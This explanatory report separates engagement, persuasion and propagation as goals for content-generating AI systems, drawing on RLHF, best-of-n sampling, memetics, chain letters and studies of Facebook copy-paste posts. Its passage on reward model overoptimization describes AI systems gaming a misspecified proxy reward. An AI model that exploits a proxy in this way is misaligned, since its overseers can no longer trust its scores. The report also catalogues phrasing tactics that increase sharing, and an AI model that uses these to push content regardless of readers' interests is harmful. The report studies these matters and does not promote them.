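# Engagement, persuasion and propagation as separate goals for AI systems that generate content

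## Three goals a content-generating system can be given

A content-generating system is an AI system that produces text, images or video that people or other AI systems take in. Examples include chatbots and the models that write advertisements, news headlines and social media posts. Whoever builds one has to decide what counts as good output, and that depends on the effect they want. A company that sells a chat companion may want people to keep talking to it. A health agency may want readers to stop believing that a vaccine is dangerous. Someone running a campaign may want each reader to send the post to five friends.

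The three goals are engagement, persuasion and propagation. Engagement is the goal of keeping a user's attention, within a session or by bringing the user back. It needs only one user and is measured by time and visits. Persuasion is the goal of changing a person's beliefs or attitudes. Opinions also change for other reasons, so showing persuasion requires comparing people who saw the content with a control group who did not. Propagation is the goal of getting content copied to new hosts. A host is any person, account, page or AI model that holds a piece of content and can pass it on. For this goal, the first reader matters as a route to a second, who must see the content before it can spread further.

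### One outcome without the others

A commuter who plays the same puzzle game on the train every morning for a year gives it a lot of attention, but the game changes none of the commuter's beliefs, and the commuter may never mention it to anyone. By contrast, a householder might read a leaflet about carbon monoxide once, in two minutes, become convinced that the boiler needs a yearly check, and then recycle the leaflet.

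Chain letters are an everyday example of propagation. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) studied 33 versions of one chain letter from 1980 to 1995. The letter was about 2,000 characters long, with promises of luck for people who passed it on and threats of death for those who did not. They estimate that some version of it probably reached millions of people, which did not require anyone to read it more than once.

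Some recipients must have copied the letter out of fear because it persuaded them that the curse was real. But *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998), a study of more than 900 letters, records other motives. Some letters carried a list of earlier senders, and people forwarded them to show off that somebody important had written to them. Parodies of chain letters, which don't depend on anyone believing in the curse, also circulated by post.

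Experiments on social media also show that attention can change without a change in opinion. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with roughly chronological ones. Over three months, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Researchers found no effect on the users' politics. On X, formerly Twitter, both changed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased activity and shifted political opinion. Researchers therefore need to measure a feed's effects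 on attention and opinion separately.

### How a system comes to pursue a goal

A system can pursue a goal, in the sense used here, without wanting anything. Some process only has to keep adjusting the system, or choosing among its outputs, according to how well those outputs bring about a particular outcome.

The most direct such process is reinforcement learning, which shapes a system's behaviour using a reward, a number that the training program returns after each output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the core loop. The system observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and an update then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a complete reply, and one number usually covers the whole reply. The arithmetic is the same whatever the number measures. A reward based on minutes of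 further conversation would train the system for engagement, one based on a change in a survey answer would train it for persuasion, and one based on a count of new hosts would train it for propagation.

Scoring every draft by hand would cost too much, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known through ChatGPT, people compare pairs of replies and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, the reward model learned from comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts, then scored the language model's replies to 31,000 prompts during training. An advertiser could similarly train a reward model on old advertisements and their click-through rates (clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared).

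Developers usually hold the process back a little. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so that training seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's outputs differ from the starting model's. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the new model stays to the starting model, even when a bigger change would raise the score.

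Choosing among finished drafts can have much of the same effect without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring draft. If the developer then trains the model on the selected drafts, the method is called rejection sampling.

A platform's ranking algorithm makes a similar choice among posts written by other people or their AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by a weighted sum of predictions, such as the probability that a user will click on a post and the probability that they will like it. The algorithm decides which posts get an audience without changing the posts themselves, but anyone who wants an audience has reason to write more like the posts that got one.

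Selection can also happen without a designer. Chain letters became better at circulating though nobody directed the process. At some point a copyist mistakenly changed a demand for 5 copies within 24 hours into a demand for 24 copies, and the altered letter spread well. In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending in "It Works" to one letter, and within a few years its descendants had replaced the millions of similar letters that lacked the postscript. VanArsdale thinks that most successful changes were deliberate, but that their inventors often did not foresee why they would succeed. Bennett and colleagues found traces of this selection in the text. The parts that a letter needed to keep circulating stayed fixed, while an unfamiliar name such as Carlo Dadditt appeared in more than twenty spellings.

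### Dawkins and the meme

Richard Dawkins (1976) gave the best-known version of the idea that a piece of culture can be judged by how well it gets copied, apart from any good it does the people who copy it. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, he proposed that culture has its own replicators, as biology has genes. He called a unit of cultural transmission a "meme" and gave tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches as examples. In his account, a meme is successful if its copies last, it produces many of them, and they resemble the original. He thought the number of copies was much more important than how long any one of them lasts.

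Biologists who met a puzzling custom had looked for some advantage to the people practising it. Dawkins's main point was that a trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself". He gave an example in notes to the 1989 edition. Nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne", although Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne". Dawkins guessed that the hiss of the *s* and the hard *k* in "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who does not know the words picks up the wrong ones. The extra words spread without changing anyone's opinion or benefiting the singers.

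Dawkins insisted that talk of memes "trying" to spread was shorthand. It means that the variants we see tend to be the ones whose features got them copied. He was also less sure of the theory than many of its later followers. In 1976 he conceded that he was on shaky ground over fidelity, since people who pass on an idea nearly always alter it, and in 1989 he wrote that he did not know whether human culture could really support a Darwinian process. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has since taken the objection about fidelity further, arguing that people mostly rebuild ideas in their own heads instead of copying them.

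These doubts weigh heavily against memetics as a general science of culture, but much less against the narrow use of the idea for online content. A repost is an exact copy, the platform logs it, and researchers can count new hosts without deciding what an idea is made of.

### When the measure parts from the goal

Attention, belief and spread are hard to observe, so developers train systems on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the outcome they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a proxy reward as misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Almost every proxy ranks some outputs wrongly, and how much this matters depends on how hard the system optimises.

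*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model can give three replies to a prompt. The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the reward model happens to score highly.

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
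| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives its highest score to the third reply, which is the worst of them. Anyone who checked the proxy on ordinary output would still be satisfied with it, because it correctly prefers the first reply to the second and the third rarely appears. A single draft has an average true acceptability of 0.74. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the draft with the highest proxy score, raises that to 0.84 with four drafts. The average falls to 0.73 with twenty drafts and 0.47 with a hundred, because a batch of a hundred has an 87% chance of containing the rare bad reply, which is then selected.

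Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this rise and fall in real language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, by reinforcement learning in some runs and by best-of-n sampling in others. At first the judge's score went up along with the proxy's. Later it fell while the proxy's kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling the judge's score followed

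$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They settled on the formula using batches of up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

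Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved noise, harder optimisation would still raise the true score, but by less than the proxy indicated. A decline needs something like the third reply in the table, which the proxy overrates badly and only an extensive search finds. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score the system could reach. The penalty for drifting did not raise it and worked much like stopping early in their runs, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings. Their judge was itself a model, so the exact curve may not hold for people, but the general shape has held up well enough that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats it as a common trend in best-of-n sampling.

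Facebook once removed several quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The most consequential of these terms targeted clickbait and pages that exist to show advertisements. After a month the users in this group were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years, Cunningham and colleagues report, they were less active than everyone else. Activity over one month was therefore a poor proxy for engagement, apart from any question of what the users believed or shared.

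A proxy can also miss what the user cares about. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. People reply to what angers them, and the ranking counts replies as interest. Stated values are also a proxy, since people do not always want what they say they want in a survey.

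### What platforms call engagement

"Engagement" has a much wider meaning in the industry than the one given above. Cunningham and colleagues define it as any action a user takes on an item, from a click or a comment to time spent watching. X's *About your activity dashboard* counts clicks anywhere on a post as engagement, including likes, replies, reposts, follows and clicks on the author's profile photo. X divides the total by the number of times the post appeared to get an "engagement rate". The trade publication PPC Land lists 15 "engagement types" that X's ranking system predicts, based on code X released, including blocking or muting the author and reporting the post.

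Under that usage, a repost counts as engagement, although it is the first step of propagation. Blocking an author also counts as engagement, even though users do it to avoid seeing that author again. A change of mind is not included, because no button records it.

In this report, "engagement" means the goal of holding a user's attention or bringing the user back. "Engagement signals" are the actions that platforms record, whichever goal they reflect, and they differ a good deal in what they reward. Cunningham and colleagues use "retention" for a user's choice to come back to a platform. In this report, that is "user return", and "retention" means that content stays in a host's memory or possession.

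## How spread divides into exposure, retention, conversion and onward transmission

For a post to spread, someone has to see it, take it in, remember it at least briefly and do something that puts it in front of someone else. Content can do well at one step and badly at the next, and engagement, persuasion and propagation depend on different steps.

*What makes a meme successful?* (Heylighen, 1998) divides the life of a meme, a concept taken from Dawkins, into four stages. The first is assimilation, in which a new host notices the meme, understands it and accepts it, at least enough to take it seriously. Most people would understand the claim that little green men from Mars built their car, but wouldn't accept it without very strong evidence. The second stage is retention in memory, which few memes survive. Someone who hears the result of an election in Swaziland will probably forget it within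 a week, unless they live there. In the third stage, expression, the host puts the meme into speech, text, pictures or behaviour, sometimes unintentionally, as with a way of walking. In the last stage, transmission, a physical carrier takes the expression to other people. A manuscript may end up in a shredder, or a publisher may print thousands of copies. Heylighen thought that mass media had made this the stage where successful and unsuccessful memes differ most.

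He then multiplied the four stages together to get a meme's fitness:

$$F=A\times R\times E\times T$$

$A$ is the share of encounters that end in assimilation, and $R$ is the share of assimilated memes that hosts retain, so neither can exceed 1. $E$ is the number of times a host expresses a retained meme. *Meme fitness*, Heylighen's 2001 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, describes $T$ as the number of potential new hosts that each expression reaches. $E$ and $T$ have no upper limit. A meme dies out if any factor is zero, and it can grow only if $E$ or $T$ is above 1.

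The product is the reproduction number, the average number of new exposures that one exposure leads to. An exposure is one occasion on which a host sees the content. Spread grows when the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

Heylighen also listed the traits that he expected to help a meme at each stage.

| Stage | Range of the factor | Traits that help |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 0 to 1 | Distinctiveness, novelty, simplicity, fit with what the host already believes, an authoritative source, precise wording, parts that support one another |
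| Retention | 0 to 1 | Recurrence, a response to the host's own actions, fit with existing memories, usefulness, agreement within the host's group, prompts to rehearse it (as in prayer), intolerance of rival ideas |
| Expression | 0 upwards | Ease of putting it into words or pictures, proselytism |
| Transmission | 0 upwards | Hosts' efforts at publicity, proselytism |

"Proselytism" is the degree to which a meme urges its host to spread it. Examples include the chain letter's demand for 24 copies and the Facebook posts that asked readers to copy them. Heylighen classed it among the traits that favour "selfish" memes, which spread regardless of their effect on their hosts, though he added that the same meme can also be useful to its hosts.

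He predicted that, other things being equal, a meme with more of one of these traits will become more common. But he had no way to work out $A$ or $E$ from a meme's traits. People can use the formula to organise existing measurements, but not to forecast how far a new post will spread.

### Where conversion and the three goals fit

Online, one tap on a share button both expresses a post and transmits it, so it makes sense to combine Heylighen's last two stages, expression and transmission, into one step called onward transmission. Retention includes keeping a copy as well as remembering the content, since a reposted item stays on an account's page even if the owner immediately forgets it.

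Conversion, which means adopting the belief or attitude that the content expresses, is harder to place. Heylighen made acceptance part of assimilation, so in his scheme a host has to accept a meme before passing it on. But people also share claims they think are false, to mock them or to warn their friends, and the people who posted parodies of chain letters did not fear the curse. A reader can also become convinced and tell nobody. Conversion is therefore better treated as a separate outcome than as a required step before onward transmission.

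Engagement depends on what happens during an exposure and on whether the user comes back. Persuasion depends on conversion and then on retention, because a health agency gains little if people change their minds for only an afternoon. Propagation depends on the whole loop from one exposure to the next, and attention and belief help with it only if they raise the reproduction number.

### A worked example

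Suppose that a health agency shows a message to 1,000 people. Thirty of them change their minds, and 20 share the message with 40 new people each. The first 1,000 exposures have led to 800 more, so the reproduction number is 0.8. If people in the next round behave in the same way, those 800 exposures lead to 640, then 512, and so on. The rounds add up to

$$1{,}000\,(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots)=\frac{1{,}000}{1-0.8}=5{,}000$$

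exposures. At 30 conversions per 1,000, the message changes 150 minds.

The agency could now try to make the message more convincing or try to get more people to share it.

| Version | Converted per 1,000 | Sharers per 1,000 | Reproduction number | Total exposures | Total converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 20 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 150 |
| Twice as convincing | 60 | 20 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 300 |
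| Four more sharers | 30 | 24 | 0.96 | 25,000 | 750 |

Four extra sharers per 1,000 persuade more people in total than 30 extra converts, because they enlarge every later round of sharing. The version with 24 sharers per 1,000 would beat the original even if it convinced only 7 people per 1,000, since its 25,000 exposures would yield 175 converts. An agency that counts total converts (views multiplied by the effect of each view) can therefore have good reason to choose a much less convincing message.

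This result depends on the reproduction number being close to 1. With 5 sharers per 1,000, the reproduction number would be 0.2, and the message would get 1,250 exposures and about 38 converts. A sixth sharer would add about two converts, while doubling the conversion rate would add another 38. With 25 sharers, the reproduction number reaches 1 and the sum has no limit, although in practice the audience runs out. Heylighen's 2001 page describes the usual pattern as an S-shaped curve that accelerates at first and flattens as the number of hosts approaches its maximum.

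Experiments can easily miss an advantage that builds up over many rounds of sharing. In Alberto Acerbi's study *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022), participants saw attractive and neutral versions of stories equally often and said whether they would share them. Acerbi points out that on a real platform people would see the attractive version more often because others had already shared it, so a small difference in sharing could grow.

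The arithmetic assumes that the conversion and sharing rates stay the same in every round, that the sharers' audiences do not overlap, and that changing one rate does not affect the other.

### Wearing an avatar and passing it on

Researchers can rarely count adoption and sharing separately for the same item. Jankowski, Bródka and Hamari (2016) could do so in *A picture is worth a thousand words* because they worked inside Timik.pl, a virtual world for Polish teenagers with more than 850,000 accounts, and their system logged every transfer. Users there appear on screen as cartoon figures called avatars. The researchers released five new ones that users could get only from other users. For each avatar, they recorded how often users received it, how many recipients wore it at least once, and how many sent it on.

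Two of the avatars were for Halloween, and a user could pass them on by clicking on anyone in the same virtual room. The other three took more effort to pass on, because the sender had to choose someone from a friends list and send them a private message containing a code. The researchers also ran a contest for one of the Halloween avatars, with prizes for the users who passed it to the most people.

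| Avatar | How users sent it | Times received | Wore it | Sent it on | Wearers ÷ senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween, no prizes | Click | 1,449 | 17.05% | 27.33% | 62% |
| Halloween, prizes | Click | 2,536 | 9.5% | 15.34% | 62% |
| Winter, basic quality | Message | 300 | 35% | 34.33% | 102% |
| Anniversary, premium quality | Message | 436 | 57.80% | 34.17% | 169% |
| Guy Fawkes mask, designed by users | Message | 270 | 57.41% | 35.19% | 163% |

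Jankowski and colleagues call the last column the "conversion rate", but it is the number of wearers divided by the number of senders, so it can exceed 100%. It also does not measure a change of belief, because wearing an avatar is more like using a product.

The first Halloween avatar had so many more senders than wearers that over 140 people must have passed it on without wearing it. The anniversary avatar had more wearers than senders, and over 100 people wore it but gave it to nobody.

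The contest was the part of the experiment that came closest to rewarding propagation alone. Contestants had an incentive to send the prize avatar even to people who did not want it. Users received it 75% more often than the other Halloween avatar, yet slightly fewer people wore it, 241 compared with 247. The two avatars are fairly comparable because both were premium Halloween items that users sent with a click. The anniversary avatar is harder to compare because it was made for a different occasion and its recipients were on the sender's friends list. The experiment therefore cannot separate the avatar's appeal from the effect of getting it from a friend.

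The logs also show that a constant reproduction number can describe real spread poorly. Users received the first Halloween avatar 24 times in the opening round, then 102, 284, 394, 266, 179 and 86 times in the rounds that followed. The reproduction number therefore fell from 4.25 at first to 1.39 two rounds later and 0.68 in the round after that. The anniversary avatar spread much more slowly at first, but its reproduction number stayed at 1 or above through the seventh round, and its chain of transfers was the longest of the five.

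### When multiplying the stages misleads

Heylighen's product is always correct as arithmetic, because each factor starts with the count that the previous one ended with. The intermediate counts cancel, leaving new exposures per exposure. Mistakes arise when somebody changes one factor and expects the others to stay the same. On Timik.pl, senders of the prize avatar each passed it to 6.52 people on average, compared with 3.66 for the Halloween avatar, which had no prizes. But only about 15% of people who received the prize avatar sent it on, compared with 27% for the Halloween avatar.

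The same problem affects the health agency. The table gives 300 converts for the more convincing message because it assumes that the number of sharers stays at 20. If instead only converts share, and two in three of them do, doubling the converts doubles the sharers to 40. The reproduction number then rises to 1.6, and the message spreads until it runs out of new people to reach. If most of the sharers had been making fun of the message, convincing them might have reduced sharing.

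The effect of extra sharers also depends on how many people each one reaches. Ten of the agency's 20 sharers might reach 10 people each and the other ten 70 each, which leaves the average at 40 and the reproduction number at 0.8. But if the four extra sharers all reach only 10 people, the reproduction number rises only to 0.84, and the message gets 6,250 exposures instead of 25,000.

Acerbi's *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (2016) describes two experiments that separately tested whether people choose to receive a story, whether they can remember and repeat it, and whether they choose to pass it on. Eriksson and Coultas found that disgusting content had an advantage at all three stages. Stubbersfield and colleagues compared social information with information about survival, and social information did better only at the memory stage. That advantage might disappear online,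 because a person can share a post without remembering it.

A meme's success also depends on what else is competing for attention. In *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media*, Notarmuzi and Castellano (2018) analysed a model in which each user has a short list of memes and each new arrival removes the oldest. Each meme has a fixed fitness, which determines how likely a user is to choose it to pass on. In their simplified version, an increase in the rate at which users create new memes has exactly the same effect on an existing meme as a reduction in its fitness. In the model, a large increase in machine-written posts would therefore shorten the life of every other post, however high its fitness. Luck matters too, since lifetimes varied enormously even when every meme had the same fitness. Notarmuzi and Castellano call the model a gross oversimplification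 of real social media.

### One exposure or several

The formula treats every exposure the same, but a fifth exposure may have a very different effect from the first. In simple contagion, one exposure can be enough. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) gives gossip, job advice and infectious disease as examples. In complex contagion, people need reinforcement from several others before they act. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) associates this with behaviour that is risky, costly and new to the person.

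Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, review evidence on how exposure from several sources affects spread. Romero and colleagues found that political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources, while more ordinary content often spread after one exposure. Ugander and colleagues found that the number of separate social circles inviting someone to join Facebook predicted joining better than the number of people inviting them. Findings like these could also arise because somebody with more active friends is more likely to see the content at all. Mønsted and colleagues used coordinated Twitter bots to control who saw what, and complex contagion, in which spread depends on reinforcement from several sources, still fitted the results better.

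Kozitsin and Proskurnikov's own data cover about 290,000 users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, and their likes on 308 local news posts. Users were more likely to like a post if the friends who had already liked it belonged to several unconnected groups. After the researchers accounted for this grouping and for the activity of friends of friends, users with more friends who had liked the post were less likely to like it themselves. The researchers could not see what VKontakte showed in each user's feed, so its ranking algorithm may explain part of the pattern.

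Audiences without overlap were ideal in the health agency's case, but overlap helps when people need to hear something several times before they remember it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the invented case of a folktale that each teller tells to six listeners, who need to hear it five times on average before they remember it. Each telling produces a fifth of a new teller per listener, so each teller produces $6\times 0.2=1.2$ new tellers and the tale spreads, but only if the tellers' audiences overlap. If every teller found six people who had never heard the tale, and nobody told it to them again, most of them would never learn it.

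The two kinds of contagion can also occur together, and *Social Physics* (2026) notes that researchers need suitable methods to tell them apart. Both may even occur with a single message. Someone might forward a post about giving up meat the first time they see it, but give up meat themselves only after several friends have. Onward transmission would then be a simple contagion and conversion a complex one, so the number of shares would be a poor measure of how many people had changed their diet.

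### Copied or rebuilt

Sperber's point that people rebuild ideas instead of copying them remains the main objection to memetics. Claidière and colleagues illustrate it with a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound but can't observe the meaning. When someone calls a terrier a dog, the child has to work out that the word covers all dogs and no cats. Similarly, when a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student will often write it correctly in her notes.

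If people only copied, the misspelling would pass from one set of notes to the next. Claidière and colleagues argue that culture often stays stable because of what they call cultural attraction, rather than copying. People tend to alter what they receive in the same direction because they share a language, a perceptual system and much background knowledge. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, had already argued that near-identical items need not be copies, even when each helped to cause the next. The anthropologist Scott Atran went further in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001) and called faithful transmission of culture the exception.

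Another of Claidière and colleagues' invented cases shows why this matters for the formula. English speakers have two ways of saying "data", one that sounds like Latin and one that sounds more English. In the example, each use of either version leads to five more uses of the same version. Each use of the Latin-sounding version also leads to four uses of the English-sounding one, which is easier for English speakers, but each use of the English-sounding version leads to an average of only 0.1 uses of the Latin-sounding one. The English-sounding version can then grow from 0.1% of uses to 86%. Someone who compared only how well each version reproduced itself would have predicted no change.

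Defenders of memetics reply that the amount of rebuilding depends on the medium. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, accepts that people copy gestures loosely but points out that printed text and digital images are copied very accurately. Tim Tyler argues similarly in *Memetics Criticisms*, citing retweets and file sharing. A contributor to the *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* concludes that if nearly all digital copies are faithful, fidelity can no longer explain why some items survive online and others disappear.

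Reposting copies a sentence but not a belief, because every reader still has to work out what the sentence means and whether to accept it. Two people can repost the same line about a vaccine, one as a warning and the other as a joke.

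## Facebook posts that asked to be copied

In 2009 Facebook did not yet have a share button for status updates, so a user who wanted to pass on a friend's update had to copy and paste it into their own. Some people retyped the text, and many changed a few words. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) used anonymised records of these posts to study which wordings spread. Certain requests to copy became common across thousands of unrelated posts, even though nobody was training a system to produce text that people would copy.

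The records cover more than 460 million posts from April 2009 to October 2011. Before April 2009, a 160-character limit left little room for both a message and a request to pass it on. The researchers searched for English status updates containing words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost". Nearly all the posts therefore include a request to be copied, so the researchers can compare different ways of asking but can't measure the effect of asking at all.

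### Families, variants and mutations

The researchers counted each exact wording as a variant and grouped similar variants into families. They removed punctuation and capitalization, split every text into overlapping runs of four words, and scored the overlap between texts from 0 (no runs in common) to 1. A common wording that scored below 0.2 against every existing family started a new one. This produced 4,087 families in which at least one variant had 100 copies.

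To measure mutation, they compared each post with earlier posts from the same family by the user's friends. They counted an exact match as a copy and anything else as a mutation of the most similar earlier post. The mutation rate is the share of these posts that were mutations.

The main example was a post that began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", added that no one should go broke because they get sick, and asked anyone who agreed to "please post this as your status for the rest of the day". Users copied that version more than 470,000 times. Across the post and its variants, the mutation rate was 0.11, so 89% of copies were exact. According to O'Connor's *Facebook research dives into the weird science of memes*, the post dates from September 2009 and grew to 121,605 variants in 1.14 million status updates.

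Most of these families were copied fairly faithfully, although Dawkins had worried that people alter ideas too much for selection to work on them. The exceptions were a few games with instructions to change the text, for example by adding your birthplace or your child's birth weight. Families with higher mutation rates spread about as widely as the rest.

A variant with hundreds of thousands of copies looks as though it must have had something special about it. Adamic and colleagues tested this against the Yule process, a model from biology in which every existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one and a fixed share of new copies are mutations. No variant in the model is better than any other. When mutation is rare, the share of variants that end up with exactly $y$ copies is

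$$\Pr(Y=y)=\frac{1}{y(y+1)}.$$

Half of all variants would then have a single copy, and one in 1,000 would have at least 1,000 copies through luck and an early start alone. The real families were about as unequal. Among the 123 largest, 121 followed the kind of distribution the model predicts.

Adamic and colleagues conclude that most mutations made no difference to a post's chances of spreading. Luck alone makes a few variants enormously popular, so any effect of wording has to be distinguished from luck. Lada Adamic, quoted in the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers find Facebook memes can evolve like genes*, was surprised by how well the model fitted but would not claim that memes evolve exactly as genes do.

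### Which phrases went with more copies

To look for such effects, the researchers took each four-word phrase that appeared in between 5% and 95% of a family's variants. They divided the average number of copies of the variants with the phrase by the average for the family's variants without it. A ratio of 2.84 means that variants with the phrase had 2.84 times as many copies on average.

These ratios are among the highest for phrases that appeared in at least 20 families. Adamic and colleagues put agreement and identity in one class, but the two give a reader different reasons to post.

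| What the phrase does | Phrase | Ratio | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a challenge | "see how many people" | 2.85 | 25 |
| Makes agreement the condition | "paste if you agree" | 2.84 | 25 |
| Makes agreement the condition | "post if you agree" | 1.79 | 67 |
| Tells the reader to copy | "please post this as" | 2.59 | 23 |
| Tells the reader to copy | "it as your status" | 2.23 | 28 |
| Appeals to identity or attachment | "if you love your" | 2.00 | 21 |
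| Appeals to identity or attachment | "proud to be a" | 1.79 | 20 |
| Asks for the post to stay up | "status for at least" | 1.99 | 29 |

The ratio compares totals that built up over many rounds of copying, so it does not mean that a reader who saw "paste if you agree" was 2.84 times as likely to post it. If each copy of one variant led to 11% more new copies per round than each copy of another, the first variant would be getting 2.84 times as many new copies by the tenth round.

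The ratio is also not proof that the phrase caused the difference. It isn't adjusted for a variant's age, and older variants have had longer to collect copies. A phrase can also spread because of other words in the same post. VanArsdale had this problem with the chain letter whose postscript ended in "It Works". The earliest surviving copy also has a new clause promising luck only "provided" the reader sends the letter on, and he could not tell which change did more to displace the rival letters.

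Adamic and colleagues give no margins of error, and when many phrases are compared, chance will usually have inflated some of the highest ratios. "Paste if you agree" has a ratio of 2.84 and "post if you agree" has a ratio of 1.79, though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. "Paste" may have helped by reminding people how to copy the text, or the gap may just be due to imprecise figures.

*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) makes a better-controlled comparison on Twitter, using 11,404 pairs of tweets in which the same person posted the same link twice within 12 hours, in different words. When people posted identical tweets instead, both got similar numbers of retweets, so timing was not distorting the results much. In the reworded pairs, the tweet with more retweets tended to contain more requests such as "retweet", "spread" and "please". Because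 people chose their own wording and the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest gaps in retweets, this supports the direction of the Facebook result but not its size.

### What the phrases act on

The phrase "Please post this as your status" encourages readers to pass the message on. It specifies what to do and where, but gives no new reason to believe the message. Heylighen would have called it proselytism. "See how many people" also encourages reposting, by making it a test of one's friends.

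Asking people to keep a post as their "status for at least" an hour or a day instead affects retention, and a post that stays up longer can reach more friends. People who copied the health-care post usually kept whichever time limit they had received, so "the next 24 hours" and "the rest of the day" were passed on in separate lines of copies.

Appeals to identity let readers show who they are or what they care about by sharing a post. One post described an exhausted firefighter and asked for reposts from anyone who was, loved or appreciated a firefighter, which covers almost everyone. Such a phrase may also get the post noticed when people first see it, because readers notice posts about themselves, but it doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

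Of the conditions these posts attached to copying, agreement is the easiest to mistake for persuasion. A post that says "paste if you agree" asks for copies from people who agree, and many of them may have agreed for years. The phrase could increase the number of copies by giving existing supporters a reason to post, without changing anyone's mind. Adamic and colleagues had records of what people posted but not of what they believed before or afterwards, and they had no control group, so their data cannot show whether a post persuaded people or reached people who already agreed.

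### How a good phrase got around

Useful phrases moved between families of posts. One was a prediction that 95% of readers would not copy the post but the 5% with some admirable quality would. Variants with this "won't … will" pattern averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. The pattern appeared in 144 families, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it, or one of their friends, had already used it in another post.

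Whole posts sometimes merged too. Somebody pasted an appeal about a sick child onto the end of a popular post against bullying, and users made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result. The most common version of the combined post includes a bet that 88% of readers will not repost it and praise for "the other 22", an arithmetic error that evidently did not stop people from copying it.

Other mistakes seemed to make variants less popular. Variants that had accidentally picked up Facebook's button labels, such as "comment" and "unlike", were a quarter as popular as those without them, and variants with more spelling errors were slightly less popular. Slightly shorter texts did a little better than long ones.

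People wrote all of these phrases, and many of the writers must have wanted their posts to spread. But nobody had to compare hundreds of ways of asking readers to copy a post and pick the best. Friends copied some versions more than others, so the next readers saw more of those versions, and the number of copies played the role that a reward plays in training.

### A health-care post finds new audiences

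The health-care post began as support for President Obama's health reform. Adamic and colleagues placed users on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), based on the political affiliation in their profiles. Users who posted variants of the health-care post averaged −0.87.

People then rewrote it. In one variant, no one should be frozen in carbonite because they couldn't pay Jabba the Hutt, the gangster in *Star Wars*. Its posters averaged −0.37 on the political scale. A version about being unable to afford beer reached people close to the political centre, at 0.22. Other people used the sentence against its original cause, writing that no one should die because the government is involved with health care (0.88), or go broke because the government taxes and spends (0.97). The variants circulated for two years and peaked at different times.

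The opening words had reached conservatives without the original argument. They propagated successfully, but this is not evidence of persuasion, because conservatives were posting a message that suited the views in their profiles. The averages are rough, since fewer than one in five active American users had filled in an affiliation.

Posting one variant seemed to make people less likely to post another. Only 4.36% of posts in the family came from someone who had posted a version before, and the researchers describe this as a kind of immunity. Seeing the original may have made people more likely to post a parody. Of the 61,979 users who posted a variant that was not about health care, 93.0% had at least one friend who had already posted a health-care version.

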